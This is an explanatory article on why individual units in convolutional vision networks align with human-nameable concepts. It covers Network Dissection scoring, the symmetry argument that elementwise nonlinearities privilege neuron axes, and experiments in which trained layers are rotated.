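# Why single units align with concepts in vision networks: the effects of architecture and training

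## Units, directions and how concept-aligned units are counted

A neural network for vision turns an image into a prediction, such as the name of an object or the type of a scene, through a series of layers. Each layer computes new numbers from those of the previous layer. Training adjusts the weights of all the layers to make the predictions correct, without setting targets for the middle layers. Yet researchers find single components in the middle layers of trained networks that respond to things a person can name. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) describes one that responds to table lamps and another to bicycle wheels. These matches need explaining because the same layer can be described in infinitely many coordinate systems, and a randomly chosen one shows far fewer matches.

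Most experiments on this question use convolutional networks. A convolutional layer applies a set of small learned filters at every location of its input, and each filter produces an output map, or channel, with one activation value per location. A unit is one channel or, in a layer without a spatial layout, one neuron. Researchers made many of the measurements on AlexNet, a 2012 network with five convolutional layers, conv1 to conv5, and 256 units in conv5.

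### A layer as a vector space

At one location in conv5, the 256 units give 256 numbers, which together make up a point **a** in a 256-dimensional space. The unit basis is the coordinate system of that space in which each axis is one unit. A direction is any weighted combination of the units, and its value **w**·**a** is the sum of each unit's number multiplied by its weight. A single unit is the simplest direction, with weight 1 on itself and 0 on all the others. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) uses "unit" more broadly for any single number computed from the input, including directions, but under that definition one can't ask whether units differ from other directions.

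A rotation multiplies every activation vector **a** by an orthogonal matrix Q, meaning that QᵀQ is the identity. This preserves lengths and angles. It also preserves everything that a linear readout can extract, because applying Q to the readout weights **w** as well gives the same output, (Q**w**)·(Q**a**) = **w**·**a**. For example, rotating the two-unit activation (3, 0) by 45 degrees gives about (2.12, 2.12). Neither new coordinate equals the first unit's original value of 3, but their sum divided by √2 does.

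A layer can be rotated without changing the network's predictions. Bau and colleagues write the network as g(f(x)), where f computes the layer from the image x and g computes the prediction from the layer. If the layer is rotated to r = Qf(x), g can be replaced with g′(r) = g(Qᵀr), which undoes the rotation before computing the prediction. The new network makes the same prediction on every image, so accuracy is no reason to prefer the unit axes to any others. Szegedy and colleagues had already reported in 2013 that random combinations of units looked just as meaningful as the units themselves.

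The way the network computes or learns can break the tie. A privileged basis is a coordinate system that the architecture or the training procedure treats differently from its rotations. According to *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), word embeddings, the vectors that represent words in a language model, have no privileged basis, because one can transform them by any invertible matrix, build the inverse into the next weights, and get an identical model. Most convolutional layers do have one, because they apply an elementwise nonlinearity, a function such as ReLU (which replaces negative values with zero) that acts on each unit's value separately. The definition includes training because of a finding in transformers, the architecture behind most language models. In a transformer's residual stream, the running sum of activations that its blocks read from and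 add to, the architecture does not single out any axes. Yet *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) reports extreme values concentrated on a few of the stream's coordinates and tentatively attributes them to Adam, an optimizer that rescales the update of each weight individually.

### Three claims about the axes

People who call units special may mean that the unit axes are special to the network, which is called having a privileged basis. They may mean that networks trained separately from different random starting weights end up with matching units. Or they may mean that the unit axes match human concepts more often than other directions do.

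A network could align each of its internal features with a unit even if people have no word for those features. Elhage and colleagues decline to define features by human understanding for this reason, and give the example of an unknown chemical structure that a protein-folding model might discover. Two networks could also both have strongly preferred axes but represent different visual features. If units match concepts more often than random directions do, something must have singled out the unit axes, though the match does not show what it was. Examples of striking units do not show that the axes were singled out unless they are compared with random directions.

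The literature uses the term "privileged basis" inconsistently. *Probing the Probes* (Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke, 2025) describes it as a basis in which concepts are more likely to lie along individual neurons than along arbitrary directions. This describes concept alignment, but a privileged basis is a property of the architecture. Elhage and colleagues distinguish the two because a privileged basis gives features an incentive to align with units, but features often don't align.

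### Network Dissection, step by step

The usual way to count concept-aligned units is Network Dissection, which Bau and colleagues introduced in 2017. It treats each unit as a program for outlining some concept in an image and scores how well the unit does this. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017) extended the method to more networks and training conditions.

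The concepts come from Broden, a dataset that combines five existing collections of labelled images and covers 1,197 concepts. It has 584 objects, 468 scenes, 234 object parts, 47 textures, 32 materials and 11 colours. These add up to more than 1,197, presumably because some words occur in two categories. Most labels apply to individual pixels, and a pixel can have several labels, so a black pixel on a cat's leg counts as "cat", "leg" and "black". Scene and texture labels apply to the whole image.

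The procedure runs every Broden image through the network and records each unit's activation at each location. It then sets a separate threshold for each unit, at the value the unit exceeds at 0.5% of all locations across all images, so units with generally large activations get no advantage over units with small ones. A late layer's activation map is much coarser than the image, so the procedure enlarges it to the resolution of the labels by bilinear interpolation, which fills in the values between neighbouring locations. The unit's active region consists of all locations in the enlarged map where the activation is at or above the threshold.

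The score is the intersection over union, or IoU:

IoU = Σ |M(x) ∩ L(x)| / Σ |M(x) ∪ L(x)|

Here M(x) is the unit's active region in image x, L(x) is the region with the concept's label, and the bars count pixels. Take an image of 16 pixels, in which U marks pixels where only the unit is active, C those with only the concept's label, and B those with both:

```
.  U  U  .
.  B  B  C
.  B  C  C
.  .  .  .
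```

The unit is active on 5 pixels and the concept covers 6. They share 3, and together they cover 8, so the IoU is 3/8, or 0.375. The sums in the formula run over many images, however, before the division. Add a second image where the unit is active on 4 pixels and the concept is absent, and the score falls to 3/12. With a third, where the concept covers 8 pixels and the unit stays silent, it is 3/20, or 0.15. False alarms and misses both cost. (The sums leave out images with no label of the concept's category, so that a unit for textures does not lose points on images whose textures nobody labelled.)

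A unit counts as a detector for a concept if its IoU with that concept exceeds 0.04. If several concepts pass this threshold, the unit counts only as a detector for the one with the highest IoU. A layer's number of unique detectors is the number of different concepts that have at least one detector in that layer.

The cut-off of 0.04 is very low, partly because the active region covers only about 0.5% of the pixels, which limits the score a unit can reach. If a concept covers 10% of the pixels, even a unit that never fires outside it can score at most 0.005/0.10 = 0.05. By the same rough arithmetic, no unit can pass on a concept that covers more than an eighth of the pixels, or less than about one in five thousand. The thirty units that Bau, Zhou and colleagues chose to show on the project page of *Network Dissection* score between 0.058 and 0.293. A unit with a low score can still be a useful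 detector. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, a later study by Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), describes an airplane unit with an IoU of 0.09 in VGG-16, a deeper convolutional network. Applying a simple threshold to that one unit distinguished airplanes from other objects with 85.6% balanced accuracy (chance is 50%) on a dataset the network had not trained on. The exact cut-off is a convention. Zhou and colleagues report that other values change how many units pass but leave the order of the networks stable, which matters because the count is meant for comparing networks.

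They also checked the labels against human judgement, on an AlexNet trained to classify scenes. Raters found 194 of the 256 units in conv5 interpretable. For each of these units, raters saw fifteen images with its most active patches. They accepted 91% of the descriptions that other people had written and 71% of the labels from Network Dissection. In conv1 they accepted only 37% of the Network Dissection labels, so the labels are more reliable in late layers than in early ones.

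Raters who see only the images that most strongly activate a unit can accept a label that is too broad. Oikarinen and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary unit that responds to pets. Its top images all show animals, so a rater will accept "animal", though the unit ignores bears and flamingos. IoU gives "animal" a lower score because it is too broad, and "dog" a lower score because it is too narrow. When the researchers deleted half of a concept's labels or added as many false ones, IoU was one of five measures, out of 18 tested, whose score reliably dropped in both cases. Correlation with the full range of activations, another of the five, identified the right concept more reliably than IoU on units whose function was known in advance, probably because applying a threshold discards information.

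### What the count misses

The count includes only units that match a concept labeled in Broden. Zhou and colleagues give two examples of what this misses. A unit that responds to the corner of a room isn't counted because Broden has no such label, and one that responds only to the legs of wooden stools may score too low on "chair" to be counted. A low count may therefore mean that a layer's units match no nameable concept, or only that Broden lacks labels for the concepts they match.

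The threshold also excludes weaker activations, since 99.5% of a unit's locations lie below it. Zhou and colleagues defend this tight setting with the example of two units in AlexNet's conv5. At the usual threshold, one matches paintings and the other horses, but at a loose one the best label for both is the colour brown. It is hard to say which label is correct. The tight threshold shows what a unit responds to most specifically, but Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, object that such extreme responses favour easy cases and do not represent the unit's average behaviour.

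Fong and Vedaldi mainly study concepts that groups of units represent jointly, which a unit-by-unit count cannot detect. Working mostly with AlexNet, they learned a weighted combination of a layer's units for each Broden concept and compared it with the best single unit. The combination did better on average, by up to a factor of four for colours. For recognizing whether a concept is present in an image, the gain from adding conv5 units levelled off at around 15 units for scenes and by 50 for most other categories. So a layer usually holds more information about a concept than a single aligned unit does, and a layer with few such units may still represent the concept in full.

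One reason concepts might spread out like this is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has units by giving them overlapping directions. A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles but exponentially many that are nearly so, and the overlap does little harm as long as few features are active at once. In one of Elhage and colleagues' toy networks, five rarely active features shared two dimensions, with their directions forming a pentagon. Superposition produces polysemantic units, which respond to several unrelated concepts. Network Dissection handles these units badly. A unit that outlined cats and cars perfectly and in equal measure would score 0.5 on each, and the count would include only one of them. To recover features from such a layer, researchers train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents the layer's activations using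 a few directions at a time from a large learned set. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) used one to extract many interpretable features from a small language model.

Class selectivity is easy to confuse with concept alignment, but it measures how much more a unit responds to one of the network's output classes than to the others. A snow detector in a scene classifier matches a concept well but may not be selective for any class, because snow appears in many kinds of scene. Bau, Zhu and colleagues found that in VGG-16, the units important to the most classes also matched concepts best. Researchers disagree about whether selective units matter to a network. Earlier work suggested that they may even harm performance, while *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) reports that they are crucial for recognizing particular classes.

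### Total, unique count and ratio

Network Dissection yields more than one number for a layer. Suppose that 100 of a layer's 256 units pass the cut-off and 30 of them are dog detectors. The layer then has 100 aligned units but at most 71 unique detectors, because the 30 dog units count as one. Dividing the number of unique detectors by the layer's size gives a ratio of at most about 0.28. If a change in training turned ten unaligned units into dog detectors, the total would rise to 110, but the number of unique detectors and the ratio would stay the same.

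The choice of measure can change which network ranks highest. Among the networks that Zhou and colleagues tested, ResNet-152, a very deep network with a wide last layer, has the most unique detectors, while VGG-16 has the highest ratio. They prefer the unique count as a measure of how many different concepts a layer covers, but concede that it may favour large networks.

Counts from different years can't be compared directly either. For the 2020 study, Bau, Zhu and colleagues raised the share of active locations from 0.5% to 1%, enlarged the vocabulary to 1,825 concepts, and took the outlines from a segmentation model (a network that labels every pixel) instead of from human annotators. They kept the cut-off at 0.04. Under these rules, the 512 units of VGG-16's last convolutional layer match 51 objects, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours, for a total of 93 unique detectors, or 0.18 per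 unit.

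## Why an elementwise nonlinearity singles out the neuron axes

When Bau and colleagues rotate a layer and leave the predictions unchanged, they add an operation that an ordinary network doesn't have, which multiplies the layer's output by Q after the nonlinearity. Training only adjusts weights, so the architecture treats all rotations alike only if, for every rotation, some change of weights can rotate the layer that way and keep the network's output the same. Such a change always exists without a nonlinearity, but an elementwise nonlinearity rules it out for almost every rotation.

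### Undoing a rotation with the next weights

Consider a network with two layers of weights and nothing between them, y = W₂W₁x. Its hidden layer holds W₁x. To rotate that layer, replace W₁ with QW₁. To undo the rotation, replace W₂ with W₂Qᵀ. Since QᵀQ is the identity,

(W₂Qᵀ)(QW₁)x = W₂W₁x

The old and new weights give the same output for every input, so performance on the task doesn't depend on whether a feature such as fur ends up on a single unit.

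Now put a ReLU between the two layers, y = W₂ReLU(W₁x). Let W₁ be the identity, so that the input x = (1, −1) reaches the hidden layer unchanged, and let Q be a rotation by 45 degrees. The order of the two operations now matters:

```
rotate, then ReLU:   (1, -1)  ->  (1.41, 0)  ->  (1.41, 0)
ReLU, then rotate:   (1, -1)  ->  (1, 0)     ->  (0.71, 0.71)
```

In the first line, the rotation moves the vector onto the first axis, where ReLU doesn't change it. In the second, ReLU sets the −1 to zero before the rotation.

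A second input, (0, −2), shows that no matrix in the next layer, Qᵀ or any other, can correct this mismatch. The original layer turns (1, −1) into (1, 0) and (0, −2) into (0, 0), so the two inputs remain distinct. The rotated layer first turns (0, −2) into (1.41, −1.41), and ReLU then cuts this to (1.41, 0). That is also the rotated layer's output for (1, −1), so no later layer can separate the two inputs.

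### Which transformations pass through

Some changes of coordinates do survive ReLU. If two units swap places, their outputs swap places as well, and the next weights can swap them back. If a unit's input doubles, so does its output, and the next weights can halve it. Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, worked out the complete set of such changes for several nonlinearities. A matrix A belongs to the set for a nonlinearity σ if an invertible matrix B exists such that

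σ(Ax) = Bσ(x) for every x

When this holds, the next layer's weights can undo the change by including the inverse of B. The set is a group, so combining or inverting its members always gives a member of the set. Godfrey and colleagues call it the intertwiner group of σ.

They prove that for any elementwise nonlinearity (with mild conditions on its smoothness), every member of the group only permutes the units and rescales each one separately. This is because mixing units before a nonlinearity makes them interact. Suppose A adds unit 2 to unit 1, so that the layer computes σ(x₁ + x₂). Because σ is curved or has a kink, the effect of a small change in x₁ then depends on x₂. The right-hand side of the equation only adds separate terms in σ(x₁) and σ(x₂), so the effect of x₁ there never depends on x₂, and no choice of B can make the two sides equal.

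The allowed rescalings depend on the function. ReLU allows any positive factor but no negative one, because flipping the sign of a value changes whether ReLU sets it to zero. Leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative values instead, has the same group of allowed transformations. Godfrey and colleagues don't list tanh, which squeezes every value into the range from −1 to 1, but their theorem reduces the problem to a single unit. If tanh(ax) = b·tanh(x) for every x, then b must be 1 or −1, because for large x the left side approaches 1 or −1 and the right side approaches b. Comparing the slopes at zero gives a = b, so tanh allows only permutations and sign flips.

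A nonlinearity can also act on the whole activation vector rather than on each unit separately, changing the vector's length but not its direction. For example, it can rescale a vector of length r to length tanh(r). Rotation does not change a vector's length, so applying any rotation before or after this function gives the same result. The table applies each function to the vector (1, −1), using the same 45-degree rotation.

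| Nonlinearity | What passes through it | Rotate, then apply | Apply, then rotate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Every invertible matrix | (1.41, 0) | (1.41, 0) |
| ReLU | Permutations and positive rescalings | (1.41, 0) | (0.71, 0.71) |
| tanh of each unit | Permutations and sign flips | (0.89, 0) | (1.08, 0) |
| tanh of the vector's length | Every rotation | (0.89, 0) | (0.89, 0) |

Bird (2026), in *Isotropic Activation Functions Enable Deindividuated Neurons and Adaptive Topologies*, shows how far this freedom goes. Take three layers of weights with length-only functions f₁ and f₂ between them, and leave out the bias terms for brevity. Any weight matrix W₂ factors into RΛQᵀ, where R and Q are rotations and Λ has non-zero entries only on its diagonal. Because f₁ and f₂ let rotations pass, R can move outward into the third layer's weights and Qᵀ into the first layer's:

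W₃ f₂(W₂ f₁(W₁x)) = (W₃R) f₂(Λ f₁(QᵀW₁x))

The new network computes the same function, but each unit of its middle layer now connects to only one unit of the next. Each original unit corresponds to a mixture of several new ones. In such a network, the choice of which axes to call neurons is only a convention.

In a ReLU network, the only rotations that commute with the nonlinearity are permutations of the units, since rescaling a unit changes lengths. A permutation renumbers the units, so it maps the set of axes onto itself. Godfrey and colleagues also prove the converse, that if the whole group of ReLU's symmetries, including rescalings, maps some finite set of rays from the origin onto itself, each ray must lie along a unit axis. ReLU's symmetries alone therefore determine the axes, which is the exact sense in which the architecture has a privileged basis. In a convolutional layer, the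 argument applies to the channels, because ReLU acts on each channel's value separately at every location.

The derivation covers plain stacks of layers. Residual connections add a layer's input back to its output, so the layers that share a sum must all undergo the same transformation. Godfrey and colleagues find no equivalent result for layers inside a residual block. They also leave out regularization and the training algorithm, which can remove symmetries that the architecture allows. For example, weight decay penalizes large weights, so it distinguishes between rescaled versions of the same network.

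### Tests on trained networks

To check the algebra, Godfrey and colleagues trained a five-layer convolutional network to about 87% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. They then transformed the values going into one of its ReLU layers, froze the network up to that point, and trained the later layers for another 50 epochs (passes through the data). Some runs used a random permutation with random positive rescalings, and others used a random rotation. The later layers recovered considerably more of the lost accuracy after the permutation and rescaling than after the rotation. This confirms that a rotation in front of ReLU does damage that later weights can't fully repair, but it doesn't show that the axes represent anything meaningful.

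Two separately trained networks might also differ by a transformation from the same group and still compute the same function. Godfrey and colleagues joined the early layers of one CIFAR-10 network to the late layers of another, allowing only a permutation and positive rescaling of the channels in between. Accuracy fell by less than 10 percentage points at all but one layer. With an unrestricted linear map in the same place, accuracy hardly fell at all, so the units of one network are not simply renumbered units of the other.

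Godfrey and colleagues' test with Network Dissection bears most directly on human concepts. If ReLU makes the unit axes special, rotating a layer should reduce the number of concept-aligned units where a ReLU acts on the layer and make no difference where none does. They compared three networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The first was ResNet-50, a 50-layer network in which each block adds its result to a running sum and then applies ReLU to the sum. The second was a ResNet-50 with that ReLU removed. The third was a comparable ConvNeXt, a 2022 convolutional network with no nonlinearity at that point. They rotated each layer in steps, from no rotation to a complete random one, and counted the concept-aligned units at each step.

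As the rotation grew, the share of concept-aligned units fell in the ordinary ResNet-50 but stayed about constant in the modified ResNet-50. The symmetry argument predicts this difference, and the two networks differ mainly in one ReLU per block. But the networks without the ReLU had far fewer concept-aligned units in any coordinate system, so their share also had less room to fall. The ConvNeXt result is harder to explain because the count rose with rotation, and rotation should make no difference if no axes are special. A convolutional layer inside a block of the modified ResNet-50 showed a similar rise. Neither Godfrey and colleagues nor the symmetry argument explains these rises.

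### From different axes to features on the axes

Because ReLU treats the unit axes differently from other directions, two networks with differently rotated layers can differ in training error, so training can favor one rotation over another. This alone does not explain why features would align with the unit axes, which requires a further argument that having one feature per unit would often give lower error.

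Suppose a layer must pass on how strongly an image shows fur and how strongly it shows wheels. One image has strength 1 for both, and another has no fur but wheels of strength 2. If each feature has its own unit, ReLU leaves the values at (1, 1) and (0, 2), and the next layer can recover both features. If the features are instead rotated by 45 degrees relative to the units, unit 1 receives 0.71 times the difference, fur minus wheels, and unit 2 receives 0.71 times the sum. The first image then gives (0, 1.41) and the second gives (−1.41, 1.41). ReLU cuts the second to (0, 1.41) as well, so the next layer cannot distinguish the image with both features from the one with only wheels.

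A related reason is that a unit can threshold one feature cleanly only if no other feature shares its axis. Units usually add a learned constant, the bias, before they apply ReLU. With a bias of −0.5, a unit that receives only fur outputs the amount by which fur exceeds 0.5, or zero if fur is weaker. If wheels feed into the same unit with equal weight, fur of 0.3 and wheels of 0.4 together give an output of 0.2, although neither exceeds the threshold. If wheels feed in with negative weight, they can reduce the output to zero even when fur is clearly present.

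Neither example shows that alignment is inevitable. A large positive bias can keep every value above zero, and on such inputs ReLU changes nothing, so any rotation works equally well. The neuron axes have an advantage only to the extent that the layer uses its nonlinearity. Some units also have to combine features, as when a unit computes ReLU(fur + wheels − 1) to detect images that have plenty of both. Its output represents the combination, a new feature that people may not have a word for. In superposition, some features must share axes even if sharing hurts performance.

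### An argument from quadrants

Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, offer a more formal account in an appendix. They divide the space of values before ReLU into regions according to which units are positive. With two units there are four quadrants. ReLU leaves the quadrant where both are positive as it is, and collapses the one where both are negative to a single point, zero. It flattens each of the other two onto the axis of the one positive unit. With three units there are eight regions: one stays intact, three flatten onto planes, three flatten onto single axes, and one collapses to zero. In general the number of regions that keep exactly m of K units is the number of ways to choose m units out of K. (The appendix gives K − 1 regions for two surviving units, which would make two when K is 3,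 whereas its own drawing correctly has three. The slip does not affect the reasoning.)

Images won't fall into these regions in equal numbers. If many of them fall where only one unit is positive, ReLU places them all on that unit's axis, and everything the layer passes on about them is in that unit's activation. Klindt and colleagues therefore hypothesize that units which are often active alone will be the most interpretable and form the privileged basis.

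The geometry correctly explains why activation vectors lie exactly on unit axes after a ReLU, but it applies to any weights, including a network's random initial ones. Explaining why the images on one axis should have anything in common also requires an account of training, such as the disadvantage of sharing a threshold.

Klindt and colleagues tested the hypothesis on the 256 units of an early layer in a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10. They defined each unit's interpretability index as the average similarity between the five images that activate it most strongly, computed with LPIPS, a measure of visual resemblance based on another trained network. They also measured how closely each unit's activity follows the average activity of the rest of the layer. Units that followed it more closely had a significantly lower index, as the hypothesis predicts.

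This test compares units only with other units. To support the claim that the unit axes are special, it would have to compare them with rotated directions in the same layer, ideally with and without the ReLU. The correlation also has a simpler explanation. A unit that responds to one narrow family of images will have similar top images and will seldom be active along with the rest of the layer, even without any flattening by a ReLU. Consistent with this, Klindt and colleagues find that the images that most activate interpretable units lie close together in a map of visual similarity.

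Their index is also limited because LPIPS predicted human choices about a unit's images only moderately well, and best in early layers. Its score was at most 0.71, where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect agreement gives 1. Klindt and colleagues also clustered the layer's activation vectors and treated each cluster's centre as a direction. On the index, these directions scored higher than both the units and the directions from a sparse autoencoder. They did so even in an untrained network, so part of the difference comes from the images and the architecture rather than from learning. These results are consistent with a privileged basis, since the unit axes can be better than random directions without being the best available.

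### Moving the axes

In an ordinary network the unit axes and the axes of the nonlinearity coincide, so an experiment on such a network can't tell which of the two attracts the features. Bird (2025), in *The Spotlight Resonance Method*, separates them. Instead of applying tanh to each unit's value, Bird's networks apply it along a different set of perpendicular directions b₁, b₂ and so on:

σ(x) = Σ tanh(x·bᵢ) bᵢ

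Each term takes the component of x along one direction bᵢ, applies tanh to that number, and multiplies bᵢ by the result. If the bᵢ are the unit axes, this is ordinary elementwise tanh. Otherwise it is tanh applied along rotated axes, and the units have no special role.

The main example is a small autoencoder, a network that learns to compress its input and reconstruct it, trained on the MNIST dataset of handwritten digits. Its compressed layer has 24 neurons. Bird chose 48 directions for the nonlinearity, which amount to 24 rotated axes because the positive and negative directions of each axis count separately. The nonlinearity comes only after the compressed layer, so any clustering in that layer must come from what the earlier weights have learned, not directly from tanh squeezing the values.

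Bird also removed other likely sources of preferred axes. Bird trained the networks using gradient descent with momentum instead of an adaptive optimizer such as Adam, and without normalization or regularization. The starting weights came from a distribution that is the same in all directions. The task was reconstruction rather than classification because a classifier's output layer assigns one axis to each class, which could itself cause features to align with particular axes.

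To measure alignment, Bird takes two of the chosen directions and sweeps a pointer through a full circle in the plane they span. At each angle θ the method computes

f(θ) = (activation vectors within a fixed angle of the pointer) / (all activation vectors)

and then repeats this for every pair of directions. The main experiment used an angle of about 26 degrees. If activations gather around the chosen axes, f rises each time the pointer passes one and falls in between, which gives four peaks per turn. If they gather halfway between the axes, the peaks shift by 45 degrees, and if they have no preference, f stays flat. High peaks are very unlikely to arise by chance: a direction drawn at random in 24 dimensions falls within 26 degrees of a given pointer less than once in a billion draws.

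Before training, f was close to zero at every angle. After training, it peaked at the chosen axes. In a similar network with 10 neurons and 20 directions, Bird repeated the measurement in planes spanned by random directions and in planes spanned by the unit axes, and found no such regular peaks in either. The learned activations had aligned with the axes of the nonlinearity rather than with the unit axes. So in an ordinary network, activations align with the unit axes because the nonlinearity acts along them, and these experiments detected no other reason.

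In the 24-neuron network, however, some directions had around 90% of the test images in their 26-degree cones, while many had almost none. These cones can't overlap when the axes are perpendicular, so a direction with 90% of the images leaves at most 10% for all the others. The activations align with the chosen directions, but this is far from a code in which each kind of digit has its own axis. A few other networks showed peaks only when Bird widened the cone to about 45 degrees. Some activations also clustered between the chosen directions instead of on them, most consistently in small networks whose nonlinearity used evenly spread directions, one more than the number of neurons.

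The symmetries of elementwise tanh are permutations and sign flips of the units. These map the set of unit axes onto itself, but they also map the set of diagonals, such as (1, 1) and (1, −1) in two dimensions, onto itself. Symmetry therefore determines the frame around which activations may organize, while the shape of tanh and the task determine where in that frame they settle.

### Removing the axes

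Activations follow the unit axes when those axes are rotated. To test what happens when the activation function has no preferred axes, Bird (2025), in *Emergence of Quantised Representations Isolated to Anisotropic Functions*, compared ordinary tanh with the version that scales the whole vector by a factor depending only on its length. The two functions agree exactly for any vector that lies on a unit axis and differ elsewhere. Bird trained five autoencoders with each function on CIFAR images, with 18 neurons in the compressed layer and everything else identical, and plotted the activation vectors that lie near the planes spanned by pairs of unit axes.

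With ordinary tanh, the activations contracted during training into narrow beams along the axes or along the diagonals between them. With the length-only version, they stayed spread out in all directions. The number of points in the plots rose from about 2,000 to about 200,000 over training with ordinary tanh, but stayed near 2,000 with the length-only version. An image whose activation lies on an axis counts once for every plane that contains the axis, so these are not numbers of images. Leaky ReLU and a length-only counterpart gave a similar contrast, although the two functions have little in common with tanh beyond their symmetries.

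In deeper networks, some of the length-only versions also formed clusters, but mostly away from the unit axes. The data or the task can evidently produce clusters too, and the elementwise function arranges them around its own axes. Bird also reports a slight concentration on the unit axes in some length-only networks and attributes it to the plotting method, which overlays all the planes that share an axis. The concentration also appeared when the same networks were measured in rotated coordinates, which supports that explanation. In preliminary results, the clustered networks reconstructed images slightly worse, so alignment with the axes may be a side effect of the function and not a benefit to the task.

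The experiments are good evidence that an elementwise nonlinearity is enough to draw activations towards its axes. They used small, fully connected autoencoders, with 10 to 24 neurons in the layer under study and images of at most 32 by 32 pixels. A convolutional classifier such as AlexNet has hundreds of channels per layer and class labels at its output, and its training may include dropout, normalization or an adaptive optimizer. Each of these could favour axes of its own. Bird left them out to isolate one cause, so the results can't show how much of the alignment in a full-sized vision network is due to the nonlinearity.

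### Alignment without a name

The symmetry argument alone does not show that units should match human concepts, because ReLU has the same symmetry group whether the network is trained on photographs or on noise. That conclusion also requires the task to reward features that people have names for. This assumption is plausible for photographs of everyday objects and scenes, but it is a claim about the task and the data.

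In a larger CIFAR autoencoder, Bird picked out by hand three directions that aligned strongly with the neuron axes, and interpreted them from the order in which the ten classes activated them. One responded to ships and aeroplanes at its negative end and to frogs, horses and deer at its positive end, and Bird reads it as separating sea and sky from woodland. Another separated vehicles from household pets. The last put dogs, frogs, cats and cars on the same side, and Bird suggests that it detects eyes, with headlights mistaken for them. A ranking of ten classes fits many interpretations, and Bird, who calls the readings subjective, did not test them against a labelled set of concepts such as Broden. An equally strongly aligned direction in an MNIST network responded most to the digits 1, 7, 3 and 2. Bird found its meaning hard to state, and settled on a sharp or curved shape, open to the left,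 in the upper part of the digit.

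## What happens when a trained layer is rotated

An early comparison of units with other directions found no difference between them. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) selected the images that most strongly activated one unit, using images the network had not trained on. They then did the same for a random direction, which is a randomly weighted sum of all the layer's units. Both sets of images looked coherent. In a convolutional network trained on MNIST, the top images for one unit were digits with a round stroke at the bottom, and those for one random direction were digits with a loop at the lower left. In AlexNet, the top photographs for units and for random directions also looked coherent.

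Szegedy and colleagues concluded that the unit basis is no better than a random basis for studying a layer, and that the semantic information lies in the space as a whole. They compared this to word embeddings, where directions are meaningful even though the axes can be rotated freely.

Their evidence was a few rows of images that they judged by eye, without a score or ratings from people who didn't know which rows came from units. Looking at the top images for a direction is also a lenient test. A trained layer gives similar images similar activation vectors, and a rotation preserves the distances between vectors. Images that look alike therefore get similar values along any direction and tend to rank at the top together. This is even more likely with MNIST, which has only ten kinds of image. Szegedy and colleagues noted that inspecting the top images doesn't explain how a direction behaves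 on the rest of its inputs.

### Rotating AlexNet's conv5

By 2017 the default view was that meaningful directions are common everywhere in a layer's space. Zhou and colleagues compared it with the alternative that training aligns concepts with individual units. Rotating the layer should replace one set of matched concepts with another of about the same size if the default view is right, but reduce the number of matches if the alternative is. Network Dissection can distinguish the two cases because it scores a direction on every labelled image, not only on the ten that activate it most strongly.

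"Network Dissection" (Bau et al., 2017) applies a random rotation to the 256 units of conv5 in an AlexNet trained on Places205, a collection of photographs of 205 kinds of scene. The rotation is a 256 × 256 matrix filled with normally distributed numbers, whose rows are then made perpendicular and of length 1. This procedure makes every rotation equally likely. The paper then treats each of the 256 rotated coordinates as a unit and scores it against all the concepts in Broden. The rotated layer had 80% fewer unique detectors than the original, though it held exactly the same information.

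The result of a single rotation could be due to chance, so they repeated the test ten times on each of two AlexNets, one trained on Places365, a larger set of scenes, and the other on ImageNet. The number of unique detectors fell in both networks, and it fell further in the Places365 network, which started with more.

For each of five concepts, Zhou and colleagues also compared the best unit with the best rotated axis. For most of them, the unit had a higher IoU and more consistent top images. For heads, the rotated axis had top images that looked highly consistent, but its IoU over the whole dataset was lower. Someone judging by eye, as Szegedy and colleagues did, would have counted that axis as a head detector. A random direction can have coherent top images and still be a poor detector, so the two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Even so, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues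 cited the 2013 result in 2025 as a challenge to the idea that neurons are privileged.

### Why mixing the units destroys the match

Each rotated axis is a weighted sum of all 256 units, and its squared weights add up to 1. A typical weight is therefore about 1/√256, or 0.06. The largest weight on an axis is usually about 0.19, which accounts for less than 4% of the squared total. Even the largest of all 65,536 weights in the matrix is usually below 0.3, so no rotated axis comes close to isolating a unit.

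Each unit's largest weight across the 256 new axes is likewise about 0.19. A simplified example shows how this affects an IoU score. Suppose every unit's value is independent noise with a standard deviation of 1, one unit's value rises by 5 wherever there is a dog, and dogs cover 0.5% of all pixels. Network Dissection marks the top 0.5% of locations as active, so this unit is active on about 94% of the dog pixels and has an IoU of about 0.89. On the new axis where this unit has the most weight, a dog raises the value by only 0.19 × 5 = 0.95, while the combined noise from all the units still has a standard deviation of 1. That axis is active on about 5% of the dog pixels and has an IoU of about 0.03, below the cut-off of 0.04.

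Real activations are less tidy, since many are zero after ReLU and units often respond together. This may be why a fifth of the detectors remain. If many units respond to the same thing, a random mixture of them can still respond to it, and Fong and Vedaldi found that colours in particular are spread over many units. Some matches may also be accidental, because 256 axes and 1,197 concepts make about 306,000 pairs, and one pair above the cut-off is enough for a detector.

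Bau and colleagues also rotated the Places205 network part of the way, in five equal steps. Any rotation in 256 dimensions consists of 128 rotations in separate planes, each by its own angle. A partial rotation multiplies all these angles by a fraction α. For a random rotation, the angles are spread almost evenly between 0 and 180 degrees, so we can use this distribution and α to calculate how much weight a unit keeps on its own axis.

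| α | Largest angle | Unit's weight on its own axis | Share of the axis's squared weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 36° | 0.94 | 87% |
| 0.4 | 72° | 0.76 | 57% |
| 0.6 | 108° | 0.50 | 25% |
| 0.8 | 144° | 0.23 | 5% |
| 1.0 | 180° | about 0.06 | 0.4% |

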